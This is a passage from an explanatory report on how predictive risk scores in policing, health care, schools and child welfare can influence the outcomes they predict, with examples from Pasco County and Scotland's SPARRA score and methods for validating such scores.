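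The office phased out the checks, citing staff shortages and the need to focus on fentanyl. The number of checks fell from 229 in 2021 to two in 2022. In January 2023 the office introduced a list of "focused offenders", which does not use a score or random checks. The plaintiffs pointed out that checks fell most steeply after they sued in March 2021, but the judge warned against assuming that the lawsuit had caused the drop.

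The case ended in December 2024, just before trial. Under the *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024), the four plaintiffs received $105,000 from a sheriffs' insurance fund. The sheriff promised not to resume a similar process of listing people and repeatedly visiting them without suspicion, and the court kept the power to enforce the agreement. According to the agreement, some checks, including visits at night, went beyond the implied permission anyone has to knock on a door, and checks interfered with the plaintiffs' family relationships and liberty.

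Wilson says that the sheriff admitted violating the Constitution, but in the settlement agreement the sheriff denies liability. The sheriff's office told FOX 13 that settling was "strictly a financial decision" (*Pasco Sheriff's Office settles lawsuit over controversial data-driven policing program*). The court had ruled that the written policies were not unconstitutional on their face, but the case settled before it decided whether deputies had applied them unconstitutionally.

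### Did police contact raise the next score?

This kind of feedback occurs only if a score leads to police contact, the contact creates a record, and the record raises a later score. There is good evidence for some of these steps in each of Chicago and Pasco County, but no published study appears to have followed one person through all of them.

| Step | Chicago | Pasco County |
|---|---|---|
| Listing led to more contact | Measured: listed people were about 50% more likely to have a contact card | Documented: at least one check a month |
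| Contact led to arrests | Inferred: no clear rise in arrests overall | Documented for relatives; a former deputy's account for listed people |
| Arrests counted towards later scores | Documented | Documented |
| An arrest caused by listing raised someone's later score | Inferred | Inferred |

In Chicago, the last two versions of the model did not use contact cards, so a conversation with an officer would not have raised a score unless it led to something such as an arrest. Even an arrest had mixed effects, because it added to the person's arrest count but also raised their age at latest arrest, which tended to lower the score. The department also did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, which interrupted any feedback loop because arrests in that period could not change a score until the new version came out.

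In Pasco County, being targeted could lead to further targeting in more ways. Someone given a citation could miss a hearing and then be arrested, and both would raise their score. Deputies also entered information from their checks into the system, including details about friends and relatives. Analysts who chose targets by hand could have used that information even if it added no points to a score. It is less clear whether a routine check counted as a police report. If it did, someone checked once a month would have reached the threshold of five reports within five months without doing anything wrong.

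The case of Robert Jones's son shows why the feedback has only been inferred. The sheriff's office justified its attention to him by citing nine cases in which it arrested him between June 2015 and April 2016. He was a target for part of that time, and each arrest would have added points to his score. The extra visits may have led to some of the arrests, but he may also have committed every offence and been caught anyway.

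People could escape the loop. Dalanea Taylor, the only one of the four plaintiffs who had been on the list, said she stopped offending after prison. Deputies kept visiting, but she came off the list in 2019.

There is less evidence of feedback among pupils. Bacardi Jackson, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, warned of a "circular effect", in which listed children would get more attention from officers in schools and therefore more discipline, which the system also counted. Bedi and McGrory found that one officer had filed nearly two dozen reports on conversations with at-risk pupils, but they did not establish whether those reports affected anyone's rating.

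The sheriff's office has records that could help settle the question for adults. CAIR Florida asked for an anonymous breakdown of each listed person's score. That breakdown, combined with the dates of checks and arrests, could show how many points came from events after a person was listed. The office refused. A Florida appeal court has ruled that withholding the programme's records broke state law, according to Southern Legal Counsel, which led the lawsuit.

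## Scotland's hospital admission score: retraining on patients already helped

In Pasco County, an arrest that followed from a listing could raise the person's next score. Health scores usually have the opposite effect, making the outcome they predict less common in later data, because doctors use them to prevent it. Researchers in Scotland faced this problem when they built a replacement for a score that family doctors across the country could already see.

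### Who gets a score and who sees it

SPARRA (Scottish Patients At Risk of Readmission and Admission) estimates a person's chance of an emergency hospital admission in the next 12 months. The health service has used it since 2006, and its third version since 2012. Public Health Scotland recalculates the scores every month for about 80% of residents, according to the Vallejos Group's *Predicting emergency admissions in Scotland*, the developers' project page. *Differential behaviour of a risk score for emergency hospital admission by demographics* explains that the scores run from 1 to 99 and that such predictions can help direct limited primary care to the patients most likely to benefit.

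Any general practitioner (GP, or family doctor) in Scotland can see the scores after getting approval to handle the data. GPs decide how to respond to a high score. They might review the patient's medicines, arrange closer follow-up or change nothing. *SPARRA Made Easy*, a Scottish Government guide for health and social care staff, presents the data as a way to plan care for people with complex or frequently changing needs.

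*Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024) describes the fourth version of the score. The developers trained and tested it on the records of 4.8 million people from 2013 to 2018, including age, prescriptions, long-term conditions and past hospital visits. The outcome it predicts is an emergency admission or death within a year, which occurred in 9% of the records. They included deaths so that a sudden death at home would not count as a good outcome.

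The fourth version has an AUC of 0.799, against 0.781 for the third. The 50,000 people it ranked highest included about 4,000 more who were later admitted than the 50,000 ranked highest by the third.

The comparison may be unfair to the third version. GPs could see its scores throughout the period, so any admission they prevented because of a high score counts as an error by that version. The developers trained the fourth version on outcomes that already reflected GPs' help, so part of its advantage may come from predicting which patients GPs were helping. The developers could not measure this because they had no recent data from a health service without the score.

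### How retraining can withdraw help

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, describe what happens when developers ignore this problem and simply replace each model with a newer one:

1. Before any score is in use, developers fit a model to patients' records and outcomes. It estimates the risk under ordinary care, which is the untreated risk here.
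2. Doctors see the scores and help high-scoring patients, for instance by stopping a drug that makes an emergency admission more likely.
3. The developers fit a new model to the patients' records from before the help and their outcomes after it. The new model therefore estimates the risk of patients whose doctors had the old score.
4. The new model replaces the old one. Doctors no longer see the old score, so the new model describes conditions that no longer exist.

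The new model would understate the danger of the drug, because doctors had taken their patients off it.

Suppose 1,000 new patients each year have a 40% risk of hospital admission without help. GPs help everyone with a score above 30%, which halves their risk. Each year, the developers retrain the model on the previous year's outcomes.

| Year | Score in use | Help given? | Admissions | Score from the retrained model |
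|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | No | 400 | 40% |
| 1 | 40% | Yes | 200 | 20% |
| 2 | 20% | No | 400 | 40% |
| 3 | 40% | Yes | 200 | 20% |

As in the earlier dropout example, no score matches the admission rate it leads to, so the cycle never ends. If the developers had kept the original model, there would have been 200 admissions a year instead of an average of 300. Over years 1 and 2, the average score and the average admission rate are both 30%, so comparing the averages would not reveal that each score is off by 20 percentage points.

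Liley, Emerson and colleagues leave open what happens if developers train on all past years instead of only the latest. In this example, the score would stay between 30% and about 33% from year 2 onwards, but help would still switch on and off every year.

Retraining can also make a better method look worse. In one of their simulations, a crude first model misjudged people's untreated risk by an average of 12 percentage points. A better method would have reduced the average error to 6 points if trained on untreated people. When it was trained after doctors had acted on the crude model's scores, its average error was more than 21 points. An agency that saw only this result might go back to the crude method.

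### When retraining settles down

A sharp cut-off is an extreme case. Liley, Emerson and colleagues mainly study doctors who give gradually more help as the score rises. If the current score is s, the next model's score is h(s), the admission rate after doctors act on s. Higher scores bring more help, so h slopes downwards. Exactly one score then stays the same after retraining, and successive models' scores fall alternately above and below it. If the slope at that point is −1 or steeper, then unless the scores start there, they never settle there and end up alternating between two values.

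The table shows three ways of responding to the score in the example above. In each, full help halves the 40% risk.

| How much help patients get | Successive scores | Score that reproduces itself |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the score, with full help at 40% | 40%, 20%, 30%, 25%, 27.5%… | 26.7%, which retraining approaches |
| None up to 25%, rising steadily to full help at 35% | 40%, 20%, 40%, 20%… | 30%, which retraining never reaches |
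| None up to 30%, full help above it | 40%, 20%, 40%, 20%… | None |

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, who introduced the concepts of stable and optimal models, proved more generally that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β.

- **ε, the sensitivity,** limits how far the data can shift for each unit of change in the model's parameters. The shift is the "earth mover's distance", the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the points in one data set to turn it into the other.
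- **γ, the strong convexity,** is the minimum curvature of the loss function. When γ is high, the loss rises steeply as the parameters move away from their best values, so the data hold the model firmly in place.
- **β, the smoothness,** limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the data or parameters change. When β is low, a small shift in the data can't pull the best model far.

Retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If that number is below 1, the models get closer with each round.

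For a single score judged by squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1. The steepness of the response to the score, ε, is 0.5 in the table's first row and 2 in the second. With the sharp cut-off, raising the score from 30% to 30.1% changes the admission rate by 20 points, which is 200 times the change in the score. A smaller step across the cut-off gives an even larger ratio, so no finite ε is big enough and the guarantee fails.

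Retraining may still converge when the condition fails. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) proves convergence without convexity, using a slightly different assumption about how the data respond to the model. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that a higher ε is safe when the data respond only partly to the model. Suppose that only 40% of patients in the example have a GP who acts on the score. Their GPs' help lowers the overall admission rate to 32%, which is still above the cut-off, so the help continues after retraining, although the retrained model still understates the untreated risk.

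Scotland is unlikely to see yearly swings like those in the example. GPs decide for themselves how to respond to a score, which probably makes the overall response more gradual. Public Health Scotland also left the third version's model unchanged for over a decade and planned to run the fourth the same way, producing new scores each month without retraining. When Liley, Bohner and colleagues tested a model trained on data up to May 2014, it predicted admissions about equally well at five dates between 2015 and 2017. A single bad replacement model is the more realistic danger, because it could leave some patients' scores too low for years.

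### Why a stable score can be a poor one

In the table's first row, retraining settles at a score of 26.7%, which is perfectly calibrated because 26.7% of patients are admitted. But the score understates the untreated risk of 40%, so patients get only two-thirds of the full help. Among 1,000 patients, 267 are admitted, when it would have been 200 with the original score.

Part of that difference could be a reasonable saving if help is expensive. But Liley, Emerson and colleagues give an example in which a stable score leads to worse outcomes than an inaccurate one at the same cost. It has two equally large groups of patients, and doctors give more help to those with higher scores. Under the stable score, 42.8% of patients have a bad outcome. Scores of 0% for the lower-risk group and 100% for the higher-risk group are wrong for both, but they reduce this to 42.3%.

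Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, stable models are close to optimal ones. Their result concerns the loss used to train the model, which usually measures prediction error, not the number of people admitted. Stability is useful because doctors are more likely to trust a score that doesn't swing with each update, but it doesn't mean that patients are getting the right amount of help.

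### Giving GPs the higher of two scores

Liley, Bohner and colleagues advised against replacing the third version of SPARRA with the fourth. They proposed giving GPs the higher of the two scores. If the third version gives a patient 40% and the fourth gives 20% because GPs have been helping such patients, the GP still sees 40%.

The developers wrote that GPs would ideally act on the third version's score first and then on the fourth's, which estimates the risk that remains after the first round of help, but they considered this impractical. Taking the higher of the two scores slightly reduced AUC and calibration in their tests. Some of that loss may not be real, because the tests used outcomes that the third version had already influenced.

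Showing GPs the higher of the two scores protects patients only to the extent that the third version is still accurate for them. Suppose a group's untreated risk has risen from 40% to 60% since 2012, and help halves it to 30%. The third version still predicts 40% and the fourth predicts 30%, so the GP sees 40%, which is far too low. If the untreated risk has fallen instead, the old score may lead GPs to help people who no longer need it.

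It is unclear whether GPs have ever received the combined score. The Vallejos Group's undated project page says only that the fourth version will soon replace the third. No published source appears to confirm that either the fourth version or the combined score is in use.

### How many patients to hold out

The health service could instead create a holdout group by choosing some patients at random, calculating no scores for them, and training the next model on their outcomes. They would still receive ordinary care. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating*, worked out how large such a group should be. If it is too small, the next model will be inaccurate for everyone else, but if it is too large, many patients lose the benefit of the score. The total cost is:

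Total cost = k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n)

Of N patients, n are held out. The average harm to a patient without a score is k₁, and the average harm to a patient whose score comes from a model trained on n people is k₂(n). Harm could be measured by the number of emergency admissions. As n grows, k₂(n) falls, but each additional person improves the model less than the one before. The best n is the one at which holding out one more person would harm that person as much as it would help everyone else combined.

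Suppose there are 100,000 patients. Compared with a perfect score, having no score leads to 50 extra admissions per 1,000 patients, and a score trained on n people leads to 50,000/n extra admissions per 1,000.

| Patients held out | Extra admissions among them | Extra admissions among the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 100 | 2,450 | 2,550 |
| 5,000 | 250 | 950 | 1,200 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 450 | 950 |
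| 20,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 1,200 |

The best size for the held-out group is about 10,000 people. Holding out 5,000 too few is as bad as holding out 10,000 too many, so Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues advise erring on the large side. When prediction error falls in this way, the best size grows with the square root of the population, so a population 100 times as large needs a group only ten times as large.

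They also applied the method to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, one calculation gave a best group size of 10,271 women (90% interval 8,103 to 12,438) and another 13,313, or about 3% of the total. The expected number of cases was almost the same, at 8,172 and 8,164. These figures are illustrative, because the researchers used synthetic data to estimate how the score would improve with more training.

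Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that, in a large enough population, using holdout groups does less harm overall than keeping an old model or retraining it on patients whose doctors used the score. They assume that untreated risks change over time and that less accurate scores do more harm. They also assume that doctors treat held-out patients as they would if the score did not exist. But a GP who has learned what tends to produce a high score might give those patients the same help anyway. Assigning some doctors only held-out patients would reduce this problem.

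Patients who received a score but no extra help can't replace a random holdout group, because their doctors may have had good reasons not to act. The fifth of Scots who have no SPARRA score can't replace one either. Among the people excluded from the fourth version's data, mostly because they had no score, 3.4% were admitted or died within a year, compared with 8.9% of those included.

The Colorado child-welfare trial showed that a public agency can withhold scores at random, although the trial's purpose was to evaluate the score, not retrain it. No published source appears to describe a holdout group for SPARRA, though its developers have studied the ethics of using one. They had no such group when they built the fourth version, because GPs across Scotland had been able to see the third version's scores for years. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues recommend that agencies decide how to update a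 score before they deploy it.

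## How to validate a score that steers interventions

Few agencies have a holdout group of the kind that SPARRA's developers studied, so most have to validate a risk score with data that the score has already affected. A single accuracy figure from such data mixes up three questions:

- Does the score rank people correctly by their untreated risk?
- Are people better off when staff act on the score?
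- Does the agency's response to the score help to produce the label used to test it?

Suppose a child-welfare score predicts later removals with an AUC of 0.75. The children in most danger may have received high scores, or investigators may have searched harder in homes with high scores. Either way, the AUC does not show whether investigations protect children. An AUC of 0.60 is just as ambiguous, because it could come from a poor score or from a good one that led to effective help.

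### How a harmful policy can raise the AUC

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2025) shows that a score can rank people better after deployment because it has harmed them. In its example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to all patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital decides to reserve it for the patients expected to live longest. Its model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, and the hospital has withdrawn treatment from the only patients who benefited.

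The table adds illustrative figures for 500 patients of each kind.

| Policy | Slow-growing: alive after six months | Fast-growing: alive after six months | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 300 | 200 | 0.60 |
| Treat only slow-growing tumours | 300 | 100 | 0.71 |

The new policy causes 100 more deaths and raises the AUC by 0.11. The AUC depends on the gap in outcomes between the groups, and the policy changed treatment only for the group already expected to do worse. When that group's outcomes deteriorate, the gap widens and the predictions look more accurate. The same could happen if a school stopped tutoring the pupils with the worst predictions because it believed tutoring was wasted on them.

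The same reasoning shows what a change in AUC means under other policies.

| Who got help before | Who gets help now | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one | People with the worst predictions | Harm | Benefit |
| Everyone | People with the worst predictions | Benefit | Harm |
| No one | People with the best predictions | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | People with the best predictions | Harm | Benefit |

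The top row shows the dropout example, in which effective help for flagged pupils lowered the flag's AUC from 0.62 to 0.5. An agency that judged the flag by its AUC would have withdrawn a policy that was working.

These results hold when people differ in one yes-or-no characteristic, the agency used to treat everyone or no one, and the mix of people stays the same. Schools and child-welfare agencies have usually helped some people and not others, so they can't use this table to determine a score's effect. But the harmful cases do not depend on extreme assumptions. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful policies that raised the AUC by more than 0.1, and some harmful policies raised it even when the treatment worked about equally well for both groups. The model's accuracy before deployment made no difference to whether the policy did harm.

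### What good calibration can hide

Calibration can also mislead as a test. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in the same simple case, a score calibrated both before and after deployment has not changed anyone's chance of the outcome.

The argument is short. Calibration before deployment means that the score for each kind of person equals the outcome rate under the old policy. Calibration afterwards means that the same score equals the rate under the new policy, so the two rates must be equal. The difference between them is:

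New rate − old rate = (new treatment − old treatment) × effect of treatment

Here treatment is 1 if people of that kind receive it and 0 if they do not. The product is zero only if their treatment did not change or had no effect on them.

A score that stays calibrated after deployment can still be useful for making decisions, although Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that it is useless. For example, using it to end a treatment that does nothing can save money and spare people side effects. Their proof also assumes that each score belongs to only one kind of person. Suppose two groups of 100 pupils both score 40%, and a programme lowers the dropout rate to 20% in one group and raises it to 60% in the other. The overall rate is still 40%, so the score remains calibrated even though both groups' dropout rates have changed. A general rise in dropout could likewise offset the benefit of tutoring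 and leave the score calibrated. Still, the theorem gives agencies a reason not to count unchanged calibration in favour of a score they bought to change outcomes.

Developers can also calibrate a score to the outcomes it helps to produce. Perdomo shows how to do this without knowing how people will respond to predictions. After each outcome, an algorithm chooses its next prediction to offset its past errors in similar cases. The finished predictor picks at random among all the versions the algorithm used. If developers test only whether the average prediction matches the average outcome, the proof guarantees with 95% confidence an error of at most about 8 percentage points after 10,000 outcomes and 0.8 points after a million. Actual errors may be much smaller. But the algorithm needs each outcome before it makes its next prediction, which is impractical for a school that waits years to learn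 who graduates.

Perdomo proves that a calibrated predictor can explain none of the variation in outcomes. The proof uses an example in which the outcome's probability is one percentage point above any prediction of 50% or less, and one point below any higher prediction. A predictor that picks at random between 50% and slightly more than 50% is almost perfectly calibrated, but its squared error is 0.25, the same as predicting 50% for a fair coin toss. Always predicting 0% would cut the error to 0.01, because the outcome would then happen only 1% of the time.

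Predicting 100% every time would also cut the error to 0.01, because the outcome would then happen 99% of the time. If the outcome is dropping out of school, almost all students would leave under this predictor, while almost all would stay under the other. No measure of accuracy can distinguish the two, so an agency has to count how many students drop out.

### Estimating untreated risk

The simplest way to stop a score from influencing its own labels is to train and test it on data from before deployment, as Allegheny County's developers did for the second version of their tool. But those labels still reflect the help that staff gave under the old policy. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with simulated data in which treatment prevents nine-tenths of bad outcomes. Without treatment, 40% of people would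 have the bad outcome, but only 17% do because the simulated agency treats just over half of the population. A model fitted to the recorded outcomes can match that 17% and still miss more than half of the risk people would face without treatment.

Coston and colleagues therefore aim at the untreated risk, E[Y(0) | X], and fit their model only to cases that the agency left alone. These cases can stand in for the others under three assumptions:

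- **Consistency.** The recorded outcome of an untreated case is what happens without treatment, and treating one case does not affect another.
- **Exchangeability.** Among cases with the same recorded characteristics, those that staff treated would have had the same risk without treatment as those they left alone.
- **Positivity.** Staff leave alone at least some cases of every kind.

Agencies can check positivity and drop the kinds of case in which staff always intervene, since those decisions don't need a score. They can't test exchangeability, but Coston and colleagues think it may be a reasonable assumption for a child-welfare hotline because the records include the allegations and the workers' ratings of risk and danger. Those ratings probably capture much of what a worker hears in a call, but not all of it.

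Testing the model raises the same difficulty as training it. A test against all recorded outcomes penalizes correct predictions about people whom treatment protected. A test on untreated cases alone may not show how the model performs on treated ones, who often have longer records. Coston and colleagues use a doubly robust estimator, which combines the model's predictions for everyone with a correction from the untreated cases:

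Estimated untreated risk = average of [ŝ₀(X) + (1 − T)/(1 − π(X)) × (Y − ŝ₀(X))]

- ŝ₀(X) is the model's estimate of untreated risk.
- T is 1 if staff treated the case and 0 if they did not.
- π(X) is the estimated chance that staff treat a case with those characteristics.
- Y is 1 if the bad outcome happened and 0 if it did not.

The correction is zero for treated cases. For untreated cases, it is the model's error, weighted up so that each case also represents similar cases that staff treated. Re-weighting the crimes that police discover works in much the same way.

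Suppose 100 families have identical records. Staff investigate 60 of them, and callers report 16 of the other 40 again within six months. If exchangeability holds, the risk without investigation is 40%. The table shows the estimator's results when the model, the estimated chance of investigation, or both are wrong.

| Model's estimate of untreated risk | Estimated chance of investigation | Doubly robust estimate |
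|---|---|---|
| 30% (wrong) | 60% (right) | 40% |
| 40% (right) | 50% (wrong) | 40% |
| 30% (wrong) | 50% (wrong) | 38% |

If exchangeability holds, the estimate is correct when either input is, which explains the name. Suppose it fails because staff chose the 60 families whose callers sounded frightened, and 60% of those families would have faced another report without an investigation. The true untreated risk for all 100 families is then 52%, but the estimate is still 40%.

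Coston and colleagues applied the method to more than 30,000 calls to Allegheny County's hotline, with another referral within six months as the outcome. They compared their counterfactual model with a conventional one fitted to all the calls. The conventional model looked better when tested against recorded outcomes. In the doubly robust test, however, the counterfactual model ranked families better and was well calibrated, while the conventional model understated their risk.

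The researchers had no record of what would have happened to investigated families without an investigation, so they tested how well each model predicted whether a child would be placed outside the home. If staff had used each model to choose half of the families for investigation, roughly the share they were investigating, the counterfactual model would have picked out 73% of the cases that ended in placement, and the conventional model just over half. The counterfactual model had an AUC of 0.62 for predicting placement, while the conventional model had an AUC of 0.48, slightly worse than guessing.

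This is good evidence that ignoring past interventions can make a model's predictions worse. It is weaker evidence that the better model finds children in danger, because removal from home is the agency's own response and another referral may only reflect a custody dispute. Even so, removal could not replace re-referral as the outcome, because it is a selective label, with no untreated cases to learn from. An agency that wants to estimate untreated risk has to choose an outcome it can observe in people who receive no intervention.

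Past interventions can also distort tests of fairness. Coston and colleagues imagine a model that perfectly predicts which pupils will fail an exam without a tutor. Tutoring clashes with girls' sports practice, so only boys attend, and every boy who attends passes. The model then seems to raise more false alarms for boys, even though it correctly predicted who would fail without tutoring. In the hotline data, the counterfactual model similarly seemed badly calibrated by race when the researchers used recorded outcomes, because staff investigated Black families more often. Using the doubly robust test, the researchers found it well calibrated for both Black and White families.

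### Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers

Counterfactual estimates go wrong when staff act on information that is missing from the data. Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers can avoid this problem, provided that a rota or similar system assigns cases to them almost at random. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) and Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) used such comparisons to study bail decisions, which produce selective labels because outcomes after release are observed only for the defendants whom judges release.

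Suppose two judges each hear 1,000 cases of the same kind.

| | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants released | 900 | 700 |
| Released defendants who miss their trial | 180 | 105 |
| Share of released defendants | 20% | 15% |

If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict judge would release, the 200 extra releases account for 75 extra missed trials, a rate of 37.5%. We can therefore estimate how often people miss trial when the strict judge would detain them but the lenient judge would release them, without knowing what the strict judge noticed about them.

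The court can also use the lenient judge's cases to test a score, because it knows what happened to all 900 defendants whom this judge released. Removing the 200 with the highest scores leaves 700, the same number that the strict judge released. If 84 of these missed their trial, the rate is 12%. Using the score to jail those 200 as well would then have led to 21 fewer missed trials than the strict judge's decisions, with no more people in jail.

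The comparison gives no information about the 100 defendants whom even the lenient judge detained. It can also mislead if the judges differ in other ways, for instance if the lenient judge sets stricter conditions for release or detains some people whom the strict judge would let go.

Child-welfare agencies can make similar comparisons between call screeners or investigators. In a Michigan study cited by Rittenhouse and colleagues, Baron and others compared staff who received cases almost at random. Among children with the same potential for future maltreatment at home, a call about a Black child was 55% more likely to lead to foster care than a call about a White child. Call screeners accounted for up to 19% of that disparity.

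Rittenhouse and colleagues used the same approach in Allegheny County. Before the tool was introduced, the screen-in rates of Black and White children differed by 11 percentage points. The gap was 6 points among children with the same risk score, and 8.8 to 10.5 points among children with the same potential for future maltreatment. Both results can be correct, because children with the same score have similar records but only some of them would be maltreated. Even if the score is perfectly calibrated, comparing children with similar records can give a different gap from comparing children who would have the same outcome. An agency should decide which comparison it cares about before it sees the results.

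Statisticians are developing more general methods for selective labels. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes work by Ben-Michael and colleagues that clarifies current rules of thumb, adds more efficient estimates and applies them to a criminal-justice system.

### Outcomes recorded outside the agency

Better statistics can't correct the bias in an outcome that the agency records itself. Even a randomized trial can mislead if its outcome is confirmed maltreatment, because investigators who know that a family has a high score may look harder and confirm more cases. The trial would correctly measure the increase in confirmations, but the agency might wrongly conclude that the score had put children in danger or had helped investigators find children who would otherwise have been missed.

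Checking a score against an outcome recorded outside the agency is the best way to find out whether the score is producing its own label. The outcome is most useful if the people recording it don't know the score, if it covers people whom the agency left alone, and if the intervention can affect it only by changing the harm itself. Injuries recorded by hospitals came close to meeting these conditions in the Colorado trial. For policing, a survey that asks residents whether they have been victims of crime doesn't depend on where officers went, though it misses offences without a victim, such as drug possession.

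Records from outside the agency, such as hospital data, often measure the harm only loosely. Suppose that each year 25% of maltreated children and 15% of other children go to hospital with an injury. Halving the rate of maltreatment from 20% to 10% would reduce the share of all children who go to hospital with an injury only from 17% to 16%. A trial would need about 21,600 children in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that change. The agency's own records may show a much larger difference with far fewer children, but part of that difference could come from how staff look for problems.

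### Measuring the effect of acting on a score

A score that ranks untreated risk well can still fail to improve outcomes, so an agency also needs to compare outcomes with and without the score. The main designs for this comparison differ in what they require and whose outcomes they cover.

| Design | What it requires | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Random access | Chance decides which cases, workers or offices get the score | The average effect of providing the score, including cases in which staff ignore it |
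| Staggered introduction | Offices start at different times and would otherwise have followed similar trends | The effect of the score together with any training or rules introduced alongside it |
| Cut-off | Only the agency's response changes abruptly at the cut-off, and staff can't push cases across it | The effect of crossing the cut-off, for cases close to it |
| Predicting from predictions | The agency saves every prediction, and the effect of a prediction can be separated from the data behind it | The expected outcome if a person had received a different prediction |

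Van Amsterdam and colleagues think the best experiment randomly chooses which caregivers can use a model, then compares average outcomes between patients of caregivers with and without access. Randomizing workers or offices instead of individual cases prevents staff from applying what they have learned from visible scores to cases where the score is hidden. It also makes the trial less precise, because cases in the same office tend to be alike. If 20 offices handle 200 cases each and 2% of the variation in outcomes lies between offices, the 4,000 cases provide about as much information as 800 independent ones.

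**Staggered introduction.** An agency that can't train every office at once can randomly choose the order in which they start, then compare offices that have the score with those still waiting. Offices that started earlier are a poor comparison for new ones if the benefit grows with time. Suppose a score prevents one injury per 100 children in an office's first year, two in its second and three in its third. When a new office starts, its injuries fall by one per 100 that year. Injuries also fall by one per 100 in an office entering its third year, because the number prevented rises from two to three. Comparing the two changes would make the score appear to have no effect.

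Allegheny County introduced its tool everywhere on the same date, so Rittenhouse and colleagues had to find a comparison group within the county. For removals, they used abuse referrals. They found that screen-in rates for Black and White children had followed similar trends before the county introduced the tool, which supports their method for screening decisions. But the state had deleted old abuse records, so the comparison for removals could begin only in 2015. Agencies can avoid this problem by choosing a comparison group before deployment and keeping its records.

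A regression discontinuity like Wisconsin's can also measure the effect of the intervention if the cut-off changes how often staff intervene. Suppose the share of families investigated jumps from 50% to 80% at the cut-off, and the share of children with a later injury drops from 10% to 9.1%. Dividing the 0.9-point drop in injuries by the 0.3 increase in the share investigated gives an estimated three-point reduction in injury risk for children whose families were investigated because of the cut-off. This assumes that crossing the cut-off affects injuries only through the investigation.

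### Learning from saved predictions

Agencies that can't run an experiment may still have useful records. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, studied when these records are enough to work out a prediction's effect. Their method, which Wisconsin's evaluators adapted, fits a second model that takes the original prediction as an input. Its target is:

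M(x, ŷ) = E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)]

The "do" means that someone sets the prediction to ŷ, whatever the original score would have been. If the second model learns M correctly, the agency can estimate what would happen under a new score before deploying it.

With most scores, the effect of a prediction on the outcome cannot be estimated without further assumptions, because people with the same characteristics always get the same prediction. Collecting more records does not help. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three situations in which the effect can be estimated.

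The most reliable way to validate a score that steers interventions is to use randomness in the predictions. If a school district adds a small random amount to each score, similar pupils get different scores, and the district can compare their outcomes to estimate the score's effect. The district learns only the effect of small changes this way. Randomness in staff decisions can serve the same purpose, as long as the score affects people only through those decisions.

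We can also estimate a score's effect on outcomes if the inputs affect the outcome directly in a simpler way than they affect the score. Suppose a pupil's outcome depends on absences x and the prediction ŷ through αx + βŷ, and the score is ŷ = γx² + ξx. The outcome then contains the term βγx². Because the direct effect of absences is assumed to be linear, this term must come from the prediction, and dividing its coefficient by γ gives β. But if each further absence actually does more harm than the last, the method will attribute the extra harm to the score. The assumption of linearity seems hard to defend in schools or child welfare, where nobody knows the true form of the relationship.

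In the third situation, the score puts people into categories, such as high and low risk. Outcomes may then jump at the boundary while everything else changes smoothly, as in a regression discontinuity. To extend the result to people far from the boundary, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues must assume that a category has the same effect on everyone.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested the approach on census income data, to which they added invented effects of prediction. With 200,000 training records, the second model worked well in all three situations. When the score was an ordinary fixed formula, including the predictions made the second model worse than leaving them out, because it attributed effects of people's characteristics to the prediction. Like Kim and Perdomo's theory, the method assumes that a prediction about one person does not affect anyone else. They recommend using it to guide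 small changes to a score, not to justify a very different one. An agency can use the method only if it has saved its predictions, and few public data sets include them.

### High risk and large benefit

Even a perfect ranking of untreated risk may not show whom to help. Suppose a district can tutor 100 pupils and has to choose between two groups of that size. Tutoring would reduce the dropout rate from 80% to 76% in one group and from 40% to 25% in the other. Choosing the group with the higher risk scores would prevent four dropouts, while choosing the lower-risk group would prevent 15.

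An agency may still have good reasons to start with the people at highest risk. Coston and colleagues designed their main tests for that purpose because child-welfare agencies have a duty to respond to children in danger. They say their method can also be adapted to target the people who would benefit most. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that developers who want to improve treatment decisions should predict outcomes under each treatment or estimate the treatment's effect directly. Either approach usually takes more data than predicting risk, because the agency needs to know how the effect varies between different kinds of people.

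Agencies also have to weigh a more accurate score against other uses of the same money. Suppose a district tutors 100 pupils, half of whom would otherwise drop out, and tutoring keeps one in five of those in school, so ten more pupils graduate. A better score that raised the number of likely dropouts among the 100 from 50 to 55 would add one graduate, while tutoring 20 more pupils chosen with the old score would add two. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) compares these options using mathematical models and German data on long-term unemployment, and finds that enabling an agency to reach more people often does more than a modest gain in accuracy. Wisconsin's evaluation raised a similar doubt about the value of scoring individual pupils.

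These comparisons depend on how well the help works. A district that has measured only its score's AUC can't make them.

### The objection that experiments withhold help

Randomized trials and holdout groups leave some people without a score that might have brought them help. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues list people's welfare and harm to third parties among the reasons not to randomize predictions. They add that a lender who did so would have to set interest rates at random, which current regulation rules out.

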